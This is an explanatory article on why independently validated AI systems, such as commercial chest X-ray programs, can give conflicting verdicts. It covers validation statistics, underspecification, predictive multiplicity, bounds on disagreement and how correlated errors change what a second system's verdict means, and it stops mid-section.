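# What to do when independently validated AI systems disagree on a high-stakes judgment

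## What does it mean for an AI system to be validated, and for two of them to disagree?

Hospitals, forensic laboratories and AI developers use automated systems to make high-stakes judgments, such as whether a scan shows disease, whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample, or whether an AI model behaves safely. Someone usually validates such a system before they rely on it. Validation means testing the finished system on cases that have known answers and that its builders did not use to build it. Two systems can each pass such a test and then reach a split verdict, meaning that they give conflicting answers to the same question about the same case.

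Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain after a fall and has a chest X-ray. The hospital runs two programs on the image, from different companies. Program A flags a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Program B flags nothing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear such programs before sale, and it has cleared at least two for detecting pneumothorax, Annalise Enterprise (FDA, 2025) and, according to an earlier FDA form, qXR-PTX-PE. Programs of this kind do differ in practice. Hall (2026) reported that seven commercial programs, compared on 5,235 patients, found between 20.8% and 77.8% of lung cancers.

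### How a validation works

The clearance file for Annalise Enterprise shows the usual procedure. The company trained a neural network on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled. It then ran its own test on a separate set of 3,252 cases from four American hospital sites. Two radiologists labelled each case, a third settled any disagreements, and the company treated the resulting labels as correct. FDA reviewed the results and judged the program "substantially equivalent" to an earlier product from the same company.

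A network of this kind computes a score for each X-ray, and the program flags every image whose score reaches a decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program does not flag. The file gives both for pneumothorax at five thresholds. At the lowest, 0.200, sensitivity was 97.1% and specificity 88.2%, so the program would correctly flag 97 of every 100 patients with a pneumothorax and wrongly flag 12 of every 100 without one. At the highest, 0.400, sensitivity was 90.7% and specificity 96.7%, so it would flag 91 of every 100 patients with a pneumothorax and 3 of every 100 without one. With the same network and images, raising the threshold from 0.200 to 0.400 therefore leads to about six more missed cases per 100 patients with a pneumothorax and eight or nine fewer false alarms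 per 100 patients without one.

The doctor on duty needs a different number. She has a flag in front of her and wants to know how likely it is that the man has a pneumothorax. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

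In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on the X-rays of 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using CT scans to help establish the correct diagnoses. Only 21 patients, or 2.2%, had a visible pneumothorax. The program found 19 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, and correctly cleared 898 of the other 919, a specificity of 98%. But it also raised 21 false alarms, so only 19 of its 40 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 48%. If one patient in five had had a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 91%.

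This matters because test sets often contain more disease than a clinic sees. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* points out that this is hard to avoid for rare conditions, because a set drawn from routine practice would require an unmanageable number of expert readings. Predictive values depend directly on prevalence, unlike sensitivity and specificity, and can vary greatly between hospitals. Basar and colleagues found that the same program, at the same threshold, had positive predictive values for lung nodules that ranged from 13% at one hospital to 69% at another.

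### Averages and single patients

All of these figures are proportions of a group. We can't tell from a sensitivity of 95% whether the man in the emergency department resembles the 95 patients the program would catch or the 5 it would miss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a result is in her own case, but that researchers usually report average accuracy, which does not measure this.

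Models that perform well across a group of patients can still give very different estimates for the same patient. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The models differed in ordinary choices, such as the type of algorithm, the definition of tumour size and the hospital whose patients supplied the training data. Given one test patient with cancer and one without, the average model ranked the two correctly about 92 times in 100. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 (simulated) patients, the central 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one patient they spanned 0.99. With a risk of 10% as the cut-off for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the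 opposite side of the cut-off from the majority.

Validated models can disagree partly because of what their estimates mean. A model's estimate for a patient is the frequency of disease among people who share the features that the model uses. Every patient belongs to countless such groups (men of 58, men of 58 who have fallen, men of 58 who have fallen and smoke), and each group has its own frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist. They still argue that hospitals can justify using a decision rule if it does enough good across all patients, even though an equally good rule would have treated some of those patients differently. This is a fair defence of using one rule, but it is less help to a doctor who must choose between two.

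An average also applies only to the kinds of patient included in it. A system's validated range is the kinds of case that its validation included in large enough numbers to support a claim about accuracy. For Annalise Enterprise, this means patients aged 22 or older. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), it means X-rays of patients who were upright or on their backs. According to the FDA file, use with patients lying face down "may result in differences in performance". *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer category. The Turkish and Bulgarian study had only 21 pneumothoraces, so the 95% confidence interval around its 90% sensitivity runs from 71% to 97%.

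A system may still work outside the range in which it was validated, but someone has to test it again there. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, researchers tested a program built for adults on 958 X-rays of children. It caught 87.5% of all relevant abnormalities but only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A system can also move outside its validated range over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death in heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A validation therefore shows how a system performed in one place and period. Two systems that perform equally well within their validated range may also behave differently outside it, because training can leave that behaviour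 undetermined. D'Amour and Heller (2021) call this underspecification in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*.

### Three meanings of "independently validated"

The phrase "independently validated" can mean three things. It can mean that someone other than the maker ran the test. It can mean that the test used data from outside the population that supplied the training data, which medical statisticians call external validation (testing within that population is internal validation). Or, for a pair of systems, it can mean that separate teams built them.

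An outside tester and fresh data make a measured accuracy easier to believe, but they don't change which patients a program gets wrong. Suppose programs A and B both learned from the same public collection of X-rays, in which the labellers had overlooked faint pneumothoraces. Ten outside laboratories could confirm the accuracy of both programs, and both would still miss the same faint cases. Two systems have independent errors only if learning that one got a case wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did too. Separate construction is the only one of the three meanings that affects whether errors are independent, and it doesn't guarantee that they are.

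The classic evidence comes from a 1986 experiment on ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without consulting one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight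 line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Agents running on models from several companies wrote 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. These programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions directly. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the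 more their errors coincided, even across companies. A second system's verdict is therefore usually weaker evidence than its own accuracy figures suggest.

### Five sources of a split verdict

At least five things could lie behind the conflicting results on the man's X-ray, and they call for different responses.

The programs may apply different thresholds. An image that scores 0.30 on Annalise Enterprise would be flagged for pneumothorax at a hospital that had set the threshold at 0.200, but not at one that had set it at 0.400. Two rival products can disagree in the same way if one maker has tuned its program to miss very few cases and the other to raise few false alarms. The programs may then assess the evidence the same way and give different results only because their makers weighed the two kinds of mistake differently. The hospital should decide which trade-off it wants, set both programs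 accordingly and see whether they still disagree.

The two programs may have received different input data, such as an extra view of the chest or a version of the image that the X-ray machine had sharpened. Small differences like these can matter more than anyone intended. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for hip fractures that scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.52 when researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips only among similar patients with similar hospital details, such as the model of the scanner. The hospital can easily check for this problem by running both programs again on the same data. If the disagreement disappears, the hospital only has to find out which input was right, which doesn't require validating either program again.

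Sometimes the programs disagree because they define a finding differently. Basar and colleagues counted a lung nodule as present only if it was visible on the X-ray, and they treated nodules under 6 millimetres as invisible, even when a CT scan had found them. A program that marks every lesion a CT scan would confirm and a program that marks only what a radiologist could see would disagree about a 4-millimetre nodule, and both could be right. The doctor then has to choose the definition that fits her decision instead of looking for the program that erred.

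The case may also be borderline, with a faint line at the edge of the lung that could be air or a fold of skin. Experts disagree on such images too. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all of them agreed on only 52. A third program reading the same image would add little, so the useful step is to get a different kind of evidence, such as a CT scan. If no further test is possible, the doctor can only weigh the harm of treating a healthy lung against the harm of missing a collapsed one.

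Finally, the case may be unlike those in the tests. If the man had arrived strapped face down, or if the patient were a child, neither program's published accuracy would apply, so a better record would not be a reason to choose one program over the other. The case should then go to a person or a test with a known record on patients like this one.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

From the outside a borderline case and an unfamiliar one look the same, since the doctor sees two programs and two answers either way. The difference lies in the kind of uncertainty. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, belongs to the outcome itself: even the best possible model can give only probabilities for a coin toss. Lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, belongs to the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili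 may be as unsure as about the coin, but a dictionary would settle the matter. (It means head.)

What counts as noise depends on what one measures. The man either has a pneumothorax or does not, but the X-ray is not enough to tell which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly when a second is added. For the same reason, a CT scan can resolve a case that no amount of training on X-rays would.

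Textbooks often define uncertainty due to lack of knowledge as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring such uncertainty. For example, a hidden switch might determine the right answer for one kind of case and have no effect on another. A model trained only on cases the switch doesn't affect would have to guess about the cases it does, no matter how many examples it had seen. A single example of an affected case would reveal the switch and remove the uncertainty completely. Similarly, another million images of upright adults might teach the X-ray programs less about patients lying face down than a few dozen images of such patients.

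Researchers do not agree on when lack of knowledge is large. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, each certain and each the opposite of the other. The learner's lack of knowledge is as great as it can be if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. The doctor with two confident and contradictory programs is in much the same position.

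## How can systems that pass the same tests reach opposite verdicts?

Underspecification can arise when the training examples fit more than one way of reaching the right answer. Suppose programs A and B both learned from X-rays in which most patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A network could achieve a low error rate by detecting the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, the tube, or both. Any of these methods would score well on test patients from the same hospitals. But the man in the emergency department has no tube yet, so if A relies on the line and B on the tube, only A will flag him.

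In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. They distinguish this from the older problem of a mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. If the training X-rays had led every network to rely on the tube, A and B would both have missed the man, and nobody would have noticed a disagreement. In an underspecified pipeline, the choice of cue is left open, so two training runs can produce models that rely on different cues.

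### Ten retinal models and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues first released their experiments in a 2020 preprint. The networks are old by current standards, but the design is still the clearest demonstration of the effect. The researchers trained the same kind of model several times on the same data and changed only the random seed. This number, which has no medical relevance, fixes the computer's random choices during training, including the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the examples.

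One set of ten models looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten performed almost identically on the standard test of 3,712 images, but their scores spread out when the researchers tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Scores vary more when there are fewer images, but the researchers found that this was unlikely to explain the spread (p = 0.007).

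The models also differed in calibration, which is how closely estimated risks match the frequency of disease. Two models that differed only in seed had almost the same calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. At a clinic that bought the new camera, the same risk estimate would therefore have corresponded to a different frequency of disease depending on which model produced it, even though both models had the same validation record.

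In a similar test, described in the 2020 preprint, researchers used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to train 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and traces of hospital routine, such as the time of day and which tests the staff ordered. The traces of routine can also help predict kidney injury, because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. When the researchers altered these traces in the records used for testing, some of the models' decisions flipped, and the number depended on the seed. A hospital with different habits could get different warnings from two such models about the same patient.

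Outside medicine, D'Amour and Heller describe fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and did equally well on ordinary photographs. On some tests that used blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded versions, accuracy varied between the classifiers by orders of magnitude more than on the originals. A classifier's rank on one kind of degradation also poorly predicted its rank on another.

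D'Amour and Heller explain that their retinal pipeline and a similar one for skin conditions were research precursors, which the team had validated only on a random portion of the same data. Medical regulators and reporting guidelines call for more than that. An external validation that included the fifth camera would have exposed the problem, but only for that camera. Each further test rules out some candidate models, but the remaining ones can still differ on whatever that test did not cover.

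Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected figures from medical imaging studies that had trained the same model with many random seeds. The standard deviation of the score between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, where a perfect score is 1. They also simulated comparisons between two methods whose scores varied by 0.01 between seeds. A lead of one percentage point was poor evidence that the leading method was really better, however large the test set, and a confident claim required a lead of more than three points.

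This applies more to methods than to two finished programs, whose weights no longer change. It matters to a hospital when a maker retrains its program for an update, because the program may lose a one-point lead over a rival. The figures come from test sets of at most a few hundred cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation overall on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

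### From rival explanations to rival predictions

Statisticians knew that many models can fit the same data before deep learning existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among statisticians. One assumes that a random process of a known form produced the data and estimates its details, while the other treats the process as unknown and uses whatever algorithm predicts well. Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the effect was one of his main arguments against the first culture, because the data cannot show which of many equally well-fitting models generated them.

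Breiman was concerned with explanations. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) examines what the effect means for the people the models judge. Two models that disagree about why people reoffend may still make the same prediction for everyone. They may also make opposite predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

To measure it, one first has to say which models count as equally good. Let H be all models of some type, for example all scoring rules that add up weighted features. Let L(h) be the share of cases in a dataset that model h gets wrong, and let h* be the model with the lowest share. For a chosen margin ε, the Rashomon set is

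R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

With a margin of one percentage point and a best error of 20%, the set contains every model of that type with an error of 21% or less. Marx and colleagues argue for a margin above zero because the model that performs best on the available data may not perform best in use. A tiny difference in measured error is therefore a weak reason to rule out another model.

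They then define two quantities. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single model in the set contradicts the best model. In symbols, where h(i) is the prediction of model h for person i:

ambiguity = share of people i for whom some h in R(ε) has h(i) ≠ h*(i)

discrepancy = maximum over h in R(ε) of the share of people i with h(i) ≠ h*(i)

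A small invented example shows the difference. Three models predict whether each of ten people will be rearrested.

| Person | Rearrested? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |
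| 9 | no | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | no |

Model A is wrong about persons 5 and 10, B about 4 and 10, and C about 5, 6 and 9. Their error rates are 20%, 20% and 30%. If we treat A as the best model (B is equally good, so we could choose either) and set the margin at ten percentage points, all three belong to the Rashomon set. B contradicts A on persons 4 and 5, and C contradicts A on persons 6, 9 and 10. Five of the ten people therefore get a conflicting prediction from B or C, so ambiguity is 50%. Replacing A with C would change three predictions, more than replacing it with B, so discrepancy is 30%. If the margin were zero, C would fall outside the set, and both figures would be 20%.

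Discrepancy matters to an agency considering replacing its model, because it is the upper limit on how many decisions the replacement could change. Ambiguity matters to the person being judged, because someone whose case is ambiguous could have received the opposite verdict from a model the agency had almost no reason to reject.

### How common is it?

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight datasets about American defendants and prisoners, each covering 5,380 to 114,522 people. The models were linear scoring rules that predicted rearrest or failure to appear in court. For each person, a solver searched for the most accurate rule that gave that person the opposite prediction from the best rule. The person counted as ambiguous if this rule's error was within one percentage point of the best rule's. Between 4% and 53% of people were ambiguous, depending on the dataset.

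On data about COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, ambiguity for rearrest was 44%, meaning that the choice among nearly equal models could change the prediction for 44% of defendants. Discrepancy was 17%, meaning that a single rule about one point less accurate would have given 17% of defendants a different prediction. On the COMPAS data for violent crime, predictions were ambiguous for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

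The researchers missed much of this disagreement when they instead trained 1,100 ordinary logistic regression models with different settings. For rearrest, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%, and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. They also looked within the Rashomon set for rules whose accuracy differed least between African-Americans and other groups. This further requirement did not single out one model either, because 102 rules were within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

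These high figures partly reflect how hard the task is. The researchers had balanced the data so that each outcome was equally common, and the best rules were wrong about roughly a third of people. Such poor accuracy leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

### The limits on disagreement

Suppose two systems answer yes or no about the same cases, and each case has one correct answer. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more times than the total number of errors they make. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, they can disagree on at most a fraction e₁ + e₂ of the cases. For example, two systems that are each wrong on 5% of the tested cases can disagree on at most 10% of them.

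They reach that maximum only if they are never wrong together. If s is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

In the table, A and C have error rates of 20% and 30% and are both wrong about person 5, so they disagree on 20 + 30 − 2 × 10 = 30% of people. B and C share no errors, so they disagree on 50%, the sum of their error rates. Disagreement is always at least the difference between the two error rates, because s cannot exceed the smaller one.

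Marx and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a Rashomon set, in which a rival's error may exceed the best model's error, e, by up to a small margin, ε. Discrepancy is then at most 2e + ε. They also construct a case that reaches this limit. It has 100 people and two features, with 25 people having both features, 25 having neither, and 25 having each one alone. The outcome is positive for the 50 people with exactly one feature and negative for the rest. A linear rule can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. Four rules do this, each misclassifying a different group, so each has an error of 25%. Any two of them disagree about 50 people. Nobody gets the same prediction from all four, so ambiguity is 100%. The 2e limit applies to a pair of models and doesn't limit how many people get conflicting predictions across the whole set.

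Even two programs that rarely disagree overall can disagree about most of the patients that either one flags. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a pneumothorax, and two programs that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Each program misses 2 patients and raises about 20 false alarms, an error rate of 2.2%, so they can disagree about at most 44 patients, or 4.4%. In the worst case, the programs miss different patients and raise different false alarms. Then at least one program flags 60 patients, both flag only 16 of those, and neither flags the other 940. A doctor who checks one program only after the other has flagged a patient would then find that they disagree most of the time, even though they agree on more than 95% of all patients.

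For a larger group of models, the natural measure is average agreement: the probability that two models picked at random from the group give the same answer about a case picked at random. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the lowest value it can take. Suppose r of K models are wrong about a case. A disagreeing pair consists of one model that is wrong and one that is right, so there are r(K − r) such pairs. This number rises as r approaches half of K, but by less with each additional error. A fixed total of errors therefore produces the most disagreement when it is spread as evenly as possible over the cases. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a case, which is K times their average error rate, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then

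average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The denominator is the number of pairs of models. The three models in the table make seven errors in total among ten people, so μ and δ are both 0.7, and the formula gives a minimum average agreement of 53%. Agreement would be that low if each error concerned a different person. But A and C are both wrong about person 5, and A and B are both wrong about person 10, so the models disagree about five people instead of seven, and average agreement is 67%.

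For two models with the same error rate e, below one half, the formula reduces to 1 − 2e, which is equivalent to the earlier limit. For a very large group with average error e, it approaches 1 − 2e(1 − e), which is 82% when e is 10%. The bound depends only on the models' average error on a shared set of cases, so it applies even if they are not near the best or are of different types.

Real models usually agree more than their accuracy requires, because they tend to make errors on the same cases. In Singh and Castillo's own data on people released from Catalan prisons, average agreement among 78 models was 91%, far above the minimum for models of their accuracy. Ambiguity can still be high, as it is on the COMPAS data, because a person counts as ambiguous if even one possible model of the same type contradicts the best one, including a rule that a solver found by searching for a contradiction.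 Singh and Castillo call this existential multiplicity and contrast it with procedural multiplicity, the disagreement among models that a training procedure actually produces. Someone deciding whether to trust a single verdict may care about existential multiplicity, because it shows whether the verdict could reasonably have gone the other way. A hospital that wants to know how often two purchased programs will disagree needs something closer to procedural multiplicity.

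### Which kinds of randomness matter

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness in training, which D'Amour and colleagues had mostly varied together, to see which contributed to disagreement between models. The sources were the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend on any one of them. For each source, they trained 100 models while holding the other two fixed, and they trained another 100 with all three varying. They did this on three datasets of tabular measurements and two of images.

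On the tabular data, models that began from different weights disagreed more often than models that differed only in the order of examples or in dropout. Varying all three gave similar results to varying the starting weights alone. Different starting weights also spread the models' accuracies more widely, so fewer models came within the fixed margin of the best that defines a Rashomon set. Smaller Rashomon sets therefore often contained more disagreement than larger ones, so the number of near-best models is a poor guide to how many people would get conflicting verdicts.

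The three sources differed little on the images, and the difficulty of the task seemed to matter more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the models were about 93% accurate, and ambiguity was usually below 20%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects and animals, they were about 86% accurate, and ambiguity reached about 50%. Two CIFAR-10 models with 14% error each can disagree on at most 28% of the pictures, even with more than two possible answers, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Ambiguity can exceed that limit because it counts every picture on which any two of up to 100 models differ.

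Even models that gave the same answer did not always rely on the same parts of the input. Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of models that agreed, using several methods that estimate which features contributed most to a prediction. On the tabular data, these features generally overlapped least when the models had different starting weights. Such methods do not establish what a network computes, but the result fits the example of the line and the tube, in which two programs can agree about every patient with a drain and still disagree about a patient without one.

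The networks in this study were small, and the tabular and image experiments used different network designs, so the study cannot show whether the type of data or the type of network caused the difference in results. Developers can still easily apply the finding that, on tabular data, retraining with new starting weights reveals more disagreement than reshuffling the examples does.

### What separates rival products

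The models in a Rashomon set are all of one type and were trained on the same dataset, with the same labels and the same measure of error. Two companies' products share none of these by default. Most of the theory therefore describes two versions of the same program better than it describes programs A and B, so applying it to them requires some care.

The 2e limit assumes that both error rates were measured on the same cases. If company A measured a 5% error rate at its test hospitals and company B measured 5% at others, those figures don't limit how often the programs will disagree at a third hospital. To use the limit, the third hospital has to run both programs on its own patients and establish the correct diagnoses. It can then count the disagreements directly, so the formula is mainly useful for working out how many errors the programs share.

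The limit also assumes that both programs are tested against the same correct answers, but companies that define a finding differently will label some cases differently. If their labels conflict on a share q of the cases, disagreement can reach e₁ + e₂ + q. For example, two programs that each have a 5% error rate against their own labels could disagree on 20% of patients if the labels differ on 10%.

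Thresholds cause another pattern of disagreement. L(h) counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, but makers can weigh them differently and so choose different thresholds. If two programs computed identical scores and differed only in threshold, the same program would raise the flag in every split verdict. If a hospital finds splits in both directions, changing a threshold will not remove them all.

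Products on sale may differ widely in quality. Of the seven lung-cancer programs in Hall's report, the best found 77.8% of cancers and the worst found 20.8%. Two systems must disagree at least as often as their error rates differ, so these two gave opposite verdicts on at least 57% of the patients with cancer. Random seeds are unlikely to account for a gap that large, and a buyer could have seen it by comparing the programs' sensitivities at the thresholds in use.

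## How much does a second system's verdict tell you?

A hospital that compares several programs on its own patients can drop the weakest. Suppose it keeps programs A and B, which have the same error rate. Each program is then right in exactly half of the cases where they disagree, so when they later disagree about a patient, their records give the hospital no reason to side with either.

Counting the errors shows why. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of A and B, and let s again be the share of cases on which both are wrong. A alone is wrong on e₁ − s of the cases, and B alone is wrong on e₂ − s. With only two possible answers, these are all the disagreements, and A is right on the ones where B alone is wrong:

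share of disagreements on which A is right = (e₂ − s) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2s)

If e₁ equals e₂, the result is one half, however accurate the programs are and however many errors they share.

A somewhat better record is a limited guide to which system is right when two disagree. Suppose system A has an error rate of 8%, system B has one of 10%, and they disagree on 10% of cases. Then both are wrong on 4% of cases, A alone on 4% and B alone on 6%, so a hospital that always sided with A would be right on only 60% of the disagreements. That figure depends on how many errors the systems share. If they shared none, they would disagree on 18% of cases, and A would be right on 56% of those. If B made all of A's errors and some others, they would disagree on just 2% of cases, and A would be right every time.

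When a question has more than two possible answers, both systems can be wrong and still disagree. If they are equally accurate, each is right in at most half of their disagreements.

### One flag, two flags and a split

These shares combine the cases that only A flags with those that only B flags. A doctor can see which program raised the flag, and that is more informative than the programs' overall records.

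Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and two programs each detect it with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Program A flags 80 of them, along with 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so a patient whom A flags has about a 7.5% chance (80/1,070) of having the disease. The table shows the results when program B reads the same images, first if the two programs' errors are independent and then if they have a correlation of 0.4. The counts are rounded.

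| Result | Sick / healthy, independent errors | Probability of disease | Sick / healthy, correlation 0.4 | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 / 99 | 39% | 70 / 455 | 13% |
| Only one flags | 32 / 1,782 | 1.8% | 19 / 1,069 | 1.8% |
| Neither flags | 4 / 8,019 | 0.05% | 10 / 8,375 | 0.12% |

If the two programs' errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability from 7.5% to 39%. The probability falls to 1.8% if the second program doesn't flag the image, close to the 1% that applied before either program read it.

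These figures follow from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the patient is sick than if she is healthy. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the absence of a flag has one of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. By Bayes' rule, each independent result multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99. Two flags multiply them by 64, but a flag from one program and none from the other nearly cancel out, multiplying the odds by 8 × 0.22, or about 1.8.

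This is consistent with each program being right on half of the splits. If their errors are independent, A alone flags 907 patients, 16 of whom have the disease. B alone flags another 907, and A is right about the 891 who are healthy. A is therefore right on 907 of the 1,814 splits. But the program that did not flag the patient is right on 98% of the splits, because the disease is rare and most flags are false alarms.

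When two programs disagree, the split can still make disease more likely. In the Turkish and Bulgarian study, a commercial program had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 98% for pneumothorax. With two such programs, a split has a likelihood ratio of (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.98 × 0.02), or 4.6. False alarms are so rare that one program's flag is still evidence of a pneumothorax when the other program finds none. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a split raises the probability to 8.6%. If the doctor already thinks that a man with chest pain after a fall has a 20% chance of one, a split raises it to 53%.

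### Why correlation weakens agreement but not a split

In the table, correlated errors cut the value of two flags from 39% to 13% but leave the value of a split unchanged. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula behind this. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂ on some group of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then they are both wrong on this share of the group:

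shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. In the example, each program wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, so by chance both would flag 1% of them. A correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6%, for a total of 4.6%. Most of the extra double flags are false alarms, because the number of healthy patients flagged by both programs rises from 99 to 455, while the number of sick patients flagged by both rises only from 64 to 70.

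Among patients A has flagged, B flags 88% of the sick ones and 46% of the healthy ones. B's flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by only 1.9 (88/46), instead of by 8.

Correlation also makes splits less common, but by the same proportion among the sick and the healthy. If both programs have error rate p in a group, A alone flags a share p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of that group. With ρ at 0.4, 40% of the splits disappear in each group, so the probability of disease after a split stays at 1.8%.

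The cancellation is exact only if the programs are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated in the two groups. If the errors were correlated at 0.4 among the healthy and independent among the sick, a split would mean a 2.9% chance of disease, and the reverse would give 1.1%. Both figures are still low, so a doctor facing a split can estimate the chance of disease fairly well without knowing the correlation, but she needs to know it when the programs agree, including when neither raises a flag. In the example, correlation raises the number of sick patients whom both programs miss from 4 in 100 to 10 in 100.

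### How much error do AI systems share?

The overlap has an upper limit, because two systems cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use this limit to measure how useful a second system is as a check:

share of the better system's errors that disagreement exposes = 1 − shared error / min(p₁, p₂)

Two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and the weaker system would expose 90% of the better one's errors. If the weaker system instead made every error the better one makes, both would be wrong on 5% of cases, and it would expose none. The error rates are the same in both situations, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a second system is worth having.

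The researchers measured the overlap in 15 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each judged whether fixed claims were true, on five datasets that included number comparisons, common misconceptions and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. The researchers took each model's verdict both from its preference for answering "yes" over "no" and from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to predict truth from the model's internal activity.

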